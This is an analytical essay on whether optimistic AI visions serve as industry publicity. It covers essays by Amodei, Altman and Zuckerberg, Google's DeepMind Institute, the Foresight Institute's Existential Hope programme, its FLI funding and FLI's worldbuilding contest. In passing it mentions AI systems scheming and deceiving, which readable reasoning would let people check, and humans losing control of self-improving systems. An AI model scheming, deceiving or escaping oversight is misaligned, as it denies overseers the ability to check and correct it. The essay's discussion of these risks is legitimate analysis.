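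This is an open alliance. Foresight risks the loss of reputation that Holdo and Bengtsson describe if people come to see it as lending scientific respectability to an investor's campaign. The management writers John Kotter and Leonard Schlesinger observed in 1979 that a manager who co-opts someone wants an endorsement, not advice. A useful test would therefore be whether Foresight's staff criticise the prize when they disagree with it, and whether XPRIZE changes anything as a result.

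### Borrowing from the accelerationists

Advocates of caution borrow from accelerationists too. Buterin took the suffix of d/acc from e/acc in November 2023, 18 months after Jezos's announcement, and he obviously knew where it came from. He dropped e/acc's central demand, that nobody hold AI back, but kept its enthusiasm for most other technologies. He also gained from the borrowing, because people who would have ignored another warning about superintelligence were willing to read an essay that seemed to come from their own side.

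d/acc fits the four conditions for co-optation better than the word "effective" does, but it is fairly harmless. Buterin explained at length where he disagreed with e/acc, so a reader of his essay would not confuse the two. e/acc also had powerful supporters, so it was in no danger of being absorbed into d/acc. Selznick and Gamson focused mostly on what strong organisations do to weaker ones, which is also where borrowing does the most damage.

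The Foresight Institute was using the language of acceleration before Jezos, so the language cannot have come from him. Duettmann also used it in a 2019 talk, *Accelerating Toward Existential Hope*. Jezos did not need to take it from Foresight either, because Land's accelerationism was already in circulation.

Co-optation would be most direct if an accelerationist republished one of FLI's prize-winning stories, or a Foresight scenario, without its conditions. For example, a lobbyist campaigning against regulation could quote the medical advances in Foresight's Tool AI scenario and leave out that the people in it never built AGI. Critics of the two camps have relied on less direct evidence. Émile Torres points to the camps' shared intellectual origins and visions of the future, and Boucher and McAvan point to novels that were widely available.

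### Conditions that are hard to cut

Advocates can make such borrowing harder by building the condition into the story. If a vision ends with "and all this depends on good governance", a borrower can delete that line and keep the rest unchanged. In *AI 2040*, by contrast, most of the plot follows from an agreement between the American and Chinese governments to slow AI down, so a borrower who cut the agreement would have to rewrite most of the story.

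A name can also help prevent co-optation by including a condition. If people use the label "d/acc" to promote all technology equally, others can easily ask what happened to defence. "Existential hope" includes no such condition, so someone hearing the phrase for the first time could easily take it for a promise.

Legal protection is limited. Copyright can stop a company from publishing a shortened version of a story, and a trademark can stop it from calling its conference "Existential Hope", but neither prevents anyone from describing a world without disease. Holdo's work on conditional cooperation suggests that advocates can also attach conditions to their help. For example, Foresight could offer its scientists' help only to film-makers whose scripts show how people kept AI under control, although a producer with enough money could find other scientists.

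All of these measures have drawbacks. A meme about a treaty, for example, would probably reach fewer people than one about a cure. An organisation that insists on its terms will also have fewer partners, and a less careful group may take its place.

Banks's novels show how little even a thorough author can do to prevent co-optation. Nearly everything pleasant about the Culture depends on the absence of owners, yet billionaires admired it. The novelist Charles Stross, whom Boucher and McAvan quote, tells a joke about a writer who invents the Torment Nexus as a warning, only for a technology company to announce proudly that it has built one. Even a condition central to the story is easy to ignore, but it gives critics something definite to point to when a borrower leaves it out.

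## Visions and advertising from AI companies

The leaders of AI companies write their own hopeful visions, so the companies don't have to borrow anyone else's. The charge that hopeful visions are public relations is strongest here, because the author or publisher sells AI. It is unclear how far that interest explains what the leaders write.

### Dario Amodei's "compressed 21st century"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had mostly avoided describing the benefits of AI before October 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the essay he published that month, he gives four reasons:

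- Market forces will probably bring many of the benefits anyway, whereas people can greatly change the risks, so talking about risks does more good.
- AI companies that praise AI can sound like propagandists, or as if they want to distract people from its drawbacks. He also thinks it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time promoting what you sell.
- Some company leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he finds this dangerous.
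- Uploaded minds and space travel put most people off, and bring in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

He wrote the essay anyway because he thinks fear is not enough to motivate people and "we need hope as well". His warnings had also led some people to think he was a "doomer", which he says he isn't, and he wanted to correct that impression. This is a mild form of public relations, though he does it openly and under his own name.

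Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for days or weeks, and its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asks how much this intelligence would speed up different kinds of work, given that cells take time to grow, some data doesn't exist yet, and the law requires human trials before anyone can sell a drug.

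Even so, he expects enormous progress in biology. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, come about once a year and account for more than half of the field's progress, and that AI could make them at least ten times as often. Biologists would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

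Amodei's best evidence is that scientists often could have made these discoveries sooner. They had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. This suggests that a lack of ideas delayed them more than a lack of laboratory time. But CRISPR was chosen with hindsight. Biologists also pursued many clever ideas that failed, and more intelligence would help less if it still took years of experiments to learn which ideas were right.

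Amodei's forecasts include prevention and treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He calls the longer lifespan "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But the trend is a poor guide because, as he admits, the first doubling came mostly from preventing early deaths and the next would require slowing ageing.

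His forecast for cancer is easier to check. He expects deaths to fall by 95% or more, and notes that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace they would drop by 64% in 50 years and by 87% in a century (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A drop of 95% would take almost 150 years, so AI would have to do more than fit a century of progress at the current rate into a shorter period. He does call the forecasts guesses that will almost certainly be wrong in their details, a caveat that is rare in advertising.

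All this describes a world in which "everything goes right". In the chapters on health, the human obstacles he names are mostly rules and habits. For example, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks they should arguably have taken about two. He is less confident about politics, where he doesn't expect AI to favour democracy by itself. He wants a coalition of democratic countries to build powerful AI quickly and keep the necessary chips from their rivals. Governments could fail to meet this condition, but it also suits an American AI company, since meeting it requires building AI quickly.

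### What Amodei has said since

In 2026 Amodei published a second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, about the dangers of AI and how to reduce them without losing the benefits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises AI companies, reviewed it in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Despite reservations, he called it a good essay in many respects and said it slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic. For readers like him, a frank account of the risks may be better publicity than a hopeful vision. The critics who regard warnings as hype would agree that they work as publicity, although one blogger's reaction is weak evidence for this.

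Amodei went further on 12 September 2026, when he said the industry must slow down. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted companies to release their most advanced models more slowly but not to pause. Shane Legg, a co-founder of rival Google DeepMind, called the idea "worth considering".

A booster would not make this proposal. It would hurt Anthropic less than it might seem, because a company that slows down loses far fewer customers if its rivals slow down too. But the same is true of any rule that binds a whole industry, including the safety rules that critics of AI companies want, so it doesn't show that Amodei's motives are commercial.

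### Sam Altman's gentler story

Sam Altman of OpenAI gave a calmer account in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), published on 10 June. He wrote that "the takeoff has started", meaning the period in which AI improves very rapidly, and that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence. His main claim is that the singularity, the expected break with earlier history, will not feel like a break. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes him as saying that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and predicting that "we'll all get better stuff".

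Even friendly readers noticed that Altman was selling something. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter fasterplease, called him "hardly a disinterested observer". Pethokoukis took the essay seriously as an attempt to both inform and persuade, and thought the persuasion began with the title, which makes superintelligence sound manageable and even mundane. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts but objected that he was trying to convince people that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be.

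Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) is harsher. It compares many of Altman's statements to "hustles" or "pitches" and sums up his essay, which nearly 600,000 people had read, as the view that AI is all upside. That summary is unfair, because Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and suggests solving the alignment problem before making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

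The two executives do differently on the five questions for optimists:

| Question | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Is the condition named? | People reduce the risks, and democracies stay ahead | Alignment first, then wide access |
| Can it fail? | Yes, the risks could "derail everything" | Yes, but he sounds confident |
| Who must act? | AI developers, regulators and democratic governments | Mostly "we" |
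| What if they do not? | AI could do great harm or strengthen dictators | He says little |
| Would the speaker accept delay? | Slower releases, as of September 2026 | He does not propose any |

Amodei does better, partly because the table includes his later statements, which help him, but only a short essay by Altman. The last row matters most. Altman puts alignment before wide access, but he also says the takeoff has already begun. His plan includes nothing to hold back superintelligence if researchers haven't solved alignment in time.

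Altman's essay also appeared on the blog where he posts news about OpenAI's products. In October 2025, Altman (2025) used it to promise the owners of fictional characters more control over how people used those characters in Sora, OpenAI's video app. He added that many of these owners were very excited about "interactive fan fiction". People who come to the blog for the essay are therefore on a site that also promotes OpenAI's products, although this doesn't make the essay itself an advertisement.

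Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word essay, which Meta published on its website in the summer of 2026, is harder to tell apart from company publicity. In *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, Wilkins (2026) quotes Zuckerberg's surprise that so many AI developers are "so filled with doom" and takes this as a jab at Amodei. Zuckerberg also promises that everyone can share "the abundance of the future", where "can" allows for a condition but the promise doesn't include one.

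Wilkins accuses AI executives of treating public anger as a problem of trust that better messages can solve, when people object to the data centres and to what AI does to their lives. This charge is about the executives' intent, and it fits the timing of Zuckerberg's essay, which appeared during a backlash against AI. But Zuckerberg may believe that the pessimists are wrong.

### A Cambridge philosopher on a Google website

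An AI company's interest is harder to identify when it publishes someone else's vision. Stephen Cave, academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, argues in *Principles for a New Utopianism* (Cave, 2026) that avoiding an apocalypse is not enough, and that people need visions of utopia too. If AGI is going to transform society, they have to decide which transformations they want.

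Many people distrust utopias because twentieth-century governments that felt sure they knew the perfect society forced millions of people to live in it or die for it. Cave draws on that century's turmoil to propose a "pragmatic utopianism" that combines humility with hope. He explores how AGI could help establish the conditions for human flourishing. This is a more modest aim than a finished society, since people who have health, time and security can still disagree about how to live.

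Like Brendan McCord's third way, this leaves open what is good for people. Health and security are easy to agree on, but it is much less clear whether a life without paid work would count as flourishing, and AGI could force people to decide.

Cave takes AGI as given, which also suits his publisher, Google. Like the entrants in the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest, his readers consider what to do with AGI rather than whether to build it. A philosopher can reasonably make that assumption for the sake of argument, but Google is trying to build AGI, and benefits if people move on to what to do with it before they have settled whether to build it.

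Google DeepMind launched the essay's publisher, the DeepMind Institute, on 16 September 2026. Its three directors, Legg (also managing editor), Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, all work for Google or its parent company, Alphabet. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) reports that the directors want to make academic research accessible to the public and show a range of views. *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind*, from the French technology site Developpez.com, describes the institute as an in-house think tank that gives Hassabis a new outlet for his ideas.

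A disclaimer on the DeepMind Institute's home page states that researchers from Google and Google DeepMind started the platform and that readers should not take the essays as "Google's official view". This means Google doesn't have to defend everything Cave writes, but it doesn't address the worry that Google gains from AGI and chooses which essays to publish. The home page names no outside funder and advertises the institute as thinking "from the lab that pioneered the field", so readers can tell that it isn't an independent charity.

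The other essays don't read like advertising, and would make sense as an honest attempt to prepare people for AGI. In the opening essay, the directors name cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns and warn about losing control of future systems that improve themselves. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers should keep AI reasoning readable so that people can check it for scheming and deception. Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas evaluate 11 policies for coping with economic disruption.

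It would also make sense as a way for Google to look responsible. The directors say contributors "will not always agree", but essays that disagree only about how to manage AGI well can't show that the editors aren't choosing essays to benefit the company, however critical they are. An essay arguing that Google should stop trying to build AGI, or that governments should make it stop, would show this.

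Hassabis has also written hopefully about AGI. In a passage reproduced in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, he compares it to the discovery of fire and expects it to have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He adds the condition "if built and deployed responsibly" but, as is usual with such conditions, doesn't say who must meet it or what it would rule out. His essay for the institute is more specific, proposing a system for testing the capabilities of the most advanced models.

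Microsoft has a similar publication, *The Humanist Review*, with its own issues and stockists. Its *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026) pairs Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Despite the optimistic title, they discuss an open question, whether vastly greater intelligence would help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend. Links to Copilot, Windows and the Xbox shop appear above the piece on its web page.

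### The campaign for data centres

These essays are clearly different from the advertisements that a group called Build American AI began planning for Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas in the late summer of 2026. *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on the campaign, which is meant to make people more favourable to data centres. The backers include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

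The money reportedly comes from Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts to influence elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Wilkins gives the super PAC's size as $100 million. Bloomberg puts the budget for the advertisements themselves in the "millions of dollars", but Build American AI has not disclosed the exact sum.

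A spokesperson for the group told Bloomberg that driving away investment would deprive Americans of "good-paying jobs", weaken communities and undermine the country's ability to lead. They added that the stakes were too high to let "the loudest and most extreme voices" decide the country's future. But in an August survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of American adults opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points from March. The earlier Politico poll, in which supporters outnumbered opponents, now looks unusually favourable to the industry.

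The message has almost nothing in common with *Machines of Loving Grace*. The spokesperson did not mention cancer, longer lives or superintelligence. Andreessen has argued at length that AI will save lives, but the group he backs talks about jobs, investment and what voters will lose if they say no.

This is some evidence against critics who think that hopeful visions make the public more receptive to AI. The sponsors are spending millions to win permission for AI, so they have a strong reason to choose the message that works, and they chose local jobs over utopia. The evidence is limited because the campaign is about buildings, for which a promise of local jobs is more relevant than a promise to end disease. The sponsors may also use grander messages for other audiences, such as investors or engineers. But where permission depends on local voters, they seem to think that ordinary wages are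 more persuasive than the promise of a "compressed 21st century".

### What separates an essay from an advertisement

*The Gentle Singularity* differs from Build American AI's advertisements partly in disclosure. Altman and the group's sponsors all have a financial interest, but readers of the essay know that the head of OpenAI wrote it and can discount it accordingly. A voter who sees one of the advertisements would need to look up the group to learn that OpenAI's president is among its backers.

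An essay also gives readers more to argue with than an advertisement does. Amodei cites the 2% annual fall in cancer deaths, so readers can see that his forecast goes beyond the trend. A slogan about good jobs includes no number of jobs and no date. Essayists can admit things that hurt their case, as Amodei does when he says his forecasts could easily be wrong. By these standards, Zuckerberg's essay is closer to an advertisement than Amodei's is, even though it is signed and 6,500 words long.

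An essay can be sincere and still work as promotion. Amodei writes that he means his predictions "earnestly and sincerely", and there is no good reason to doubt him. A baker who loves bread also sells more of it by describing it well, and advertising agencies use sincere customers for the same reason.

Sincerity and commercial interest are also likely to go together in this industry. People who think AI will achieve little, or will certainly kill everyone, seldom found AI companies, and investors have no reason to back a founder who can't describe what success would look like. This selection helps explain why the people who run these companies believe in wonderful futures, and it could give their hopeful essays a promotional function even if every author wrote in good faith. It doesn't show whether their beliefs about AI are true.

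Two critics suggest how an honest vision could still serve its author's company. Crouch (2026) argues in *Every Era Gets Its Utopia. Ours Comes With an App* that utopias exist mostly because they "legitimize the present by describing a potential future". Wealthy ancient Egyptians, for example, were buried with figurines meant to do their work in the afterlife. On this view, someone who expects AI to end disease will be more willing to tolerate a data centre nearby.

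Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, thinks AI's benefits have an unfair advantage over its risks because they are easier to imagine. People can picture cured diseases and journeys into space, whereas "loss of control over superintelligence" is an abstraction that nobody has experienced. She draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that people had become able to produce far more than they could imagine. If she is right, an author who gave equal space to benefits and risks would still leave readers with a rosier impression than the evidence supported.

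The polls are evidence against both of them, at least in the United States, where opinion of AI has worsened despite years of vivid promises. Mudd and Crouch may be right about a smaller group, the engineers, officials and investors who read 6,500-word essays.

Claims that AI is inevitable could sway these readers more than descriptions of its benefits. O'Sullivan complains that the industry's "prophets" present superintelligence as certain to arrive. Amodei wrote in 2024 that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable", unless the risks derail it, and Altman wrote in 2025 that the takeoff had started. Both may believe this, but the claim is convenient for anyone who sells AI, because there is no point in refusing permission for something that will happen anyway. Amodei's call for slower releases weakens the claim, because if companies can agree to slow down, or governments can make them,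 they have some choice about when powerful AI arrives.

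## Philanthropic money and its influence on content

Nonprofits that produce hopeful visions have no AI to sell, so the charge that they do publicity for the industry depends much more on who funds them. Some of the funding for the Foresight Institute's Existential Hope programme is publicly documented. The programme's largest known funder is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns against the race to superintelligence.

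### FLI's grants to Existential Hope

An FLI grant page published in July 2023 records $1,000,000 to the Foresight Institute for Existential Hope. Another, published that October, records $290,000 for Existential Hope and a programme called Tech Tree. A page published in July 2026 records a further $485,000 to expand Existential Hope.

The publication dates are misleading, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists the first grant in its *2022 Grants* and the latest in its *2025 Grants*. Grantable, a website that compiles tax filings, also lists $247,000 from FLI to Foresight for a worldbuilding course and toolbox, apparently in 2024. The four grants total just over $2 million.

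The table compares each grant with Foresight's total revenue, using the tax figures in ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*.

| Year | FLI grant | Foresight's revenue | Grant as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1,000,000 | $2.4 million | 42% |
| 2023 | $290,000 | $3.6 million | 8% |
| 2024 | $247,000 | $9.4 million | 3% |
| 2025 | $485,000 | Not in ProPublica's figures | Unknown |

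These shares are rough, since Foresight may have received some of the money in a different year from the one FLI lists. But they suggest that FLI was a dominant donor in 2022 and one of several by 2024. FLI may still pay for most of Existential Hope, which is only one of Foresight's programmes and has no published budget.

The stated purpose of the grants also changed. In 2022 Existential Hope was meant to create resources and coordinate a community of "future-positive" organisations. By 2025 its "core objective" was to create "compelling, actionable visions" with more participation from around the world. The grant pages don't show whether FLI asked for this change or Foresight proposed it.

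### Where FLI's money comes from

FLI was a small charity until 2021. According to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, its revenue rose from about $480,000 in 2020 to $549.5 million in 2021. Most of the increase came from Vitalik Buterin, who gave FLI a huge amount of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values the gift at $665.8 million. Estimates differ, probably because the price of such tokens changes quickly and falls when someone sells a lot of them.

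The Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls the donation "large and unconditional" and says it partly serves as an endowment, which helps guarantee FLI's independence. FLI spent about $16 million in 2021 and ended the year with assets of $537 million, enough to continue at that rate for more than 30 years without another donor. In 2025 it did only limited fundraising and covered the rest of its spending from these reserves.

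Buterin has since become uneasy about how FLI uses his money. CoinDesk (2026) reports that he raised his concerns with FLI several times before making them public, and that FLI had moved away from the approach he believed in. He also praised some of its recent work, including a declaration on "pro-human" AI and research on how to avoid concentrating power. He would not have needed to complain in public if he had been able to steer FLI towards his own d/acc.

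Other donors have links to AI companies. Elon Musk, who now owns one, paid for FLI's first grants for AI safety research soon after it was founded in 2014. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists $626,000 in general support for FLI between 2017 and 2020. Open Philanthropy's main funder was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who later invested in Anthropic. These sums are much smaller than Buterin's gift, and they came before FLI's recorded grants to Existential Hope.

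FLI spends much of its money trying to restrict the companies that a publicist for AI would want to help. More than 33,000 people signed its 2023 letter asking for a pause. In 2024 it supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, and asked independent experts to grade six AI companies on safety. The experts found that the companies trying to build AGI had no adequate plan for controlling it. FLI has since gathered signatures for a statement against unsafe superintelligence.

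The Future of Life Institute (FLI) itself makes a version of the critics' charge. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) says that promises to "cure disease" or "solve climate change" have served to justify "a corporate race" to build more powerful systems. FLI funded research on whether such benefits require that much capability. More than 100 people or teams applied, and ten received $15,000 each for work on subjects such as maternal mortality and poverty.

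FLI has its own interest in hopeful visions, because a slowdown will look like a sacrifice with no reward unless people believe they can have the benefits of AI without racing to superintelligence. So if Existential Hope is publicity for FLI, its main known funder, it promotes a campaign that AI companies mostly dislike.

### Foresight's other donors

Two of Foresight's other named donors, Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz, have invested in Anthropic. Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and FLI, led the company's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant recommendations for wealthy donors, lists $175,000 for Foresight from Tallinn in 2025. In its 2026 round it lists $769,000 from Tallinn, a further $293,000 marked separately, and $51,000 from Moskovitz.

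Both men could therefore gain financially if hopeful visions made people more willing to permit AI. But their other donations would be an unlikely choice for an investor who mainly wanted to raise the value of a stake in Anthropic. In the same 2026 round, Tallinn gave $1,017,000 and Moskovitz gave $480,000 to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. Tallinn also gave $1,305,000 to the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2040* plan would slow down Anthropic too.

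The grants to Foresight were for general support, so its staff could spend them on Existential Hope or on other work. About $1.5 million of the $3.7 million that Foresight spent in 2024 went to its AI safety programme, according to Foresight Institute's *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026).

The Foresight Institute names no donors in those accounts, and American law generally lets charities keep donors' names out of the public version of their tax returns. More than half of the value of Foresight's gifts in 2024 came in cryptocurrency, about $4.5 million compared with about $3.5 million in ordinary contributions. Foresight invites people who want to give cryptocurrency anonymously to get in touch. Donors may want anonymity for harmless reasons, such as fear of thieves.

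The accounts show that donors restricted all but about $17,000 of the cryptocurrency to AI safety and an endowment. At the end of the year, Foresight held restricted funds for whole brain emulation (copying the workings of a brain into a computer), AI safety, its nanotechnology prizes and its fellowship, but none for Existential Hope. A secret industry donor could still have supported the programme through the roughly $1 million in unrestricted contributions.

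The Foresight Institute has listed two investors as board members, Sonia Arrison of 100 Plus Capital and Brandon Goldman of Lionheart Ventures. Neither affiliation is evidence of a donation, and tax filings show that Foresight paid neither of them. But investors in new technology may be more comfortable than other people with headlines such as "When aging becomes optional".

### How a funder can shape a vision

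A funder can influence content without asking for changes, by choosing people who already agree with it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that its donors' priorities "play a guiding role", although its assessors may recommend projects outside them. Its 2026 list includes a small project to depict aligned AI in books. A funder doesn't need to tell such a project to be hopeful about alignment, but there might be fewer of these books without the money.

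The brief gives a funder more control. A request for "a good future with AGI" rules out a world that uses very little AI, which a request for "a good future with AI" would allow. Grantees can also shape their own work to suit a donor by guessing what the donor wants and offering it. FLI's grant page describes Existential Hope as a source of visions to guide technology, while Foresight Institute tells potential donors in *Fund the science and technology of the future* that it makes "the public case for accelerating beneficial science and safe AI". The two descriptions are compatible, but a donor who read only the second might expect more celebration than guidance.

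Prize judges influence visions of the future that nobody has commissioned, because entrants study the criteria, look at earlier winners and submit what they think the panel will like. Nearly 400 people or teams entered the first Existential Hope meme prize in 2025, and its judges included the psychologist Steven Pinker, a prominent believer in human progress. His presence on the panel could have attracted cheerful entries even if he judged every entry fairly.

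Funders can also contribute people, tools or a platform. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, lectured on existential risk in Foresight's worldbuilding course, according to an announcement in *elte's quick takes*. He also advised on Foresight's Tool AI scenario, which fits his case against building uncontrollable AGI. This is the clearest overlap between a funder's policy and a Foresight vision.

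Outside donors can buy a smaller role in Foresight's events. A sponsor can "co-create a talk track" at a Vision Weekend conference for $25,000, and a donor who gives $30,000 can work with Foresight's core team to support projects of the donor's choice. An AI company could buy either package. Neither includes control over the podcast or the scenarios, but conference speakers may well become the podcast's next guests.

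The hope of another grant may matter more than any of this. FLI's latest grant of $485,000 is more than half of Foresight's 2024 payroll. Staff whose jobs depend on such grants have a reason to avoid annoying FLI, and outsiders couldn't tell if they dropped an article for that reason. FLI's independence from Buterin depends on its endowment, and Existential Hope does not appear to have one.

In its 2025 list, FLI states that it has no editorial control over *Unmasking AI*, a journalism project it supports, but it makes no such statement about Existential Hope. The omission is weak evidence of interference, because journalists routinely need this assurance and producers of scenarios usually don't. FLI could still easily add the same statement for Existential Hope.

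### What FLI's contest rules excluded

FLI's 2022 worldbuilding contest is a better test, because FLI published its brief. It offered a first prize of $20,000, two prizes of $10,000, five of $2,000 and ten of $1,000, and judges could award up to five more of $2,000 each. The total was at most $70,000 before any increases for team size. In Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre explained that larger teams would get larger prizes. The prize doubled for a team of five, so a first-place team of that size would receive $40,000, or $8,000 each.

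The contest's rules influenced far more people than its prize money did, because every entrant had to accept the same assumptions about 2045 and most won nothing. According to the Future of Life Institute, 352 people entered and 20 of their worlds became finalists.

| Assumption | Futures it excluded |
|---|---|
| AGI has existed for at least five years | People ban AGI, postpone it beyond 2040 or never work out how to build it |
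| AI is transforming the world sector by sector | Societies keep AI out of most of daily life |
| The US, EU and China are in an uneasy balance | A world government, or power spread among thousands of small communities |
| There have been no major wars or global catastrophes | A disaster frightens governments into cooperating, and a better world follows |
| The world is not dystopian and the future looks bright | AGI goes badly |

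Aguirre and Yelizarova said they chose 2045 because most people alive in 2022 could imagine living to see it, and required entrants to include AGI because AI was a main concern of FLI's. Aguirre admitted some tension between such a powerful technology and such a recognisable world. He considered it the entrants' job to explain how people had kept control of AGI.

FLI also required answers to 14 prompts, some about AI's benefits and others about possible harms. Entrants had to name a major problem that AI had solved, so they couldn't describe a useless AGI. But they also had to explain how people had kept AGI safe, whether wealth had become more unequal, and how long the richest 1% and the poorest 20% could expect to live. Another prompt was about which human rights people respected less than in 2022, a question an advertising agency would be unlikely to ask.

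The rules made at least one entrant write a story the entrant found hard to believe. On the Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast *Imagine A World*, the entrant called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to develop as fast as it did in the story and for people to handle it well enough to survive. The entrant's best guess was that AGI would arrive more slowly. FLI had told entrants that they were not making predictions, and it broadcast the criticism. But someone who read the story without hearing the interview would not know that its author doubted it.

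Entrants still had considerable freedom. One person who discussed the rules under the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) launch post later became a finalist, with an entry depicting a world where better methods of governance made people better able to develop AI safely. When FLI introduced the podcast, it stressed that it was not endorsing any one idea.

The visions can also influence the funder. FLI wanted policy ideas from the entries, and said that several of its existing policy projects had begun at a worldbuilding event in 2019. A contest would be less useful to a funder that already knew exactly what it wanted people to say.

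The assumption that AGI will exist is the one that most resembles industry publicity. FLI probably chose it because AGI made the exercise interesting, but an AI company could have written the same rule for worse reasons. Three years after the contest, a Foresight programme that FLI funded published a Tool AI scenario that would have broken this rule, unless the people in that world went on to build AGI by 2040.

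The Future of Life Institute has paid artists for gloomy work about AI as well as hopeful work, on similar terms. Its 2024 contest on the risks of superintelligence attracted more than 180 entries. The prizes, a top prize and five others of $10,000 each, also totaled $70,000.

### Evidence from medicine and universities

Researchers have measured the effect of sponsorship much more thoroughly in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for the health research network Cochrane, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

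A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would too. That difference is large enough to mislead a doctor who reads only sponsored studies.

The usual measures of trial quality did not explain the difference. A company can run a careful trial and still choose a weak rival treatment for comparison, which is similar to giving the researchers a brief. It may also sponsor trials mainly of products that already look promising, which would explain some of the difference. Comparing trial results can't fully separate these explanations.

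The figure of 1.27 doesn't measure how much FLI's money changes a hopeful vision. A drug company profits from a specific product, whereas FLI sells nothing, and a story set in 2045 can't be checked against a correct answer. The review is still a good reason to doubt people who say their honesty protects them from a sponsor's influence, since most of the researchers in the sponsored trials could have said the same.

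Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla studied a case closer to AI in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compares large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They looked at computer science faculty at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Toronto and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from these technology companies. The Abdallas argue that such money can improve a company's image, affect which questions researchers ask and help the company find sympathetic academics.

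The study reports how common the funding is, but not whether funded professors reached friendlier conclusions than unfunded ones. Professors whose funding could be traced may also differ from the rest. The comparison with tobacco is extreme, because tobacco companies paid for research to cast doubt on a danger they knew about. The study is most useful here for its account of how funders choose questions. A professor can study honestly whether an algorithm is fair without ever asking whether a company should use it, much as an entrant in FLI's contest could write honestly about life with AGI without asking whether people should build it.

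### Is Existential Hope industry publicity?

Judging by the public record, the AI industry has not paid for Existential Hope as publicity. The programme's main known funder wants governments to restrict AI companies, and even the donors who invested in Anthropic have funded campaigners trying to stop or slow its work. Foresight invites Google DeepMind staff onto its podcast, but that does not make them donors. The programme is therefore quite different from the DeepMind Institute, whose publisher is trying to build AGI.

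Foresight has not published Existential Hope's budget, a full list of donors or its agreements with FLI, so outsiders cannot rule out a contribution from an AI company. A cautious funder also does not guarantee cautious content. The programme FLI supports also publishes headlines that present ageing as optional and disease as curable without stating any conditions, and AI companies could benefit from those headlines without paying for them.

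The funders do have some influence. FLI's contest rules changed what people wrote, and the Tool AI scenario is close to Aguirre's position, though that similarity may come from shared beliefs rather than from money. Foresight was already asking its supporters to pay for meetings on AI safety in 2018, four years before FLI's first recorded grant. It was also already writing about "selectively" advancing technology, a phrase that appears almost word for word on FLI's 2023 grant page. Foresight's enthusiasm for longer lives and nanotechnology is older still, and it has continued since the grants began.

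If FLI's money has changed Existential Hope, it has therefore probably made the programme's visions more careful about AGI, not less. For a better comparison, readers who don't know the funders would need to check Foresight's visions from before and after 2022 for statements of conditions, failures and who has to act. Interpreting the result would still require knowing who paid for what. A $25,000 sponsorship from an AI company would be minor next to FLI's $2 million, but an undisclosed gift as large as FLI's would change the conclusion.

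## A corporate-sponsored contest for optimistic films: the Future Vision XPRIZE

Google has publicly backed the Future Vision XPRIZE, a contest for short, optimistic science-fiction films, since it opened on 9 March 2026. The organisers have published the brief, the judges' names and the winner, so the contest is a useful case for anyone who suspects that sponsors shape hopeful visions.

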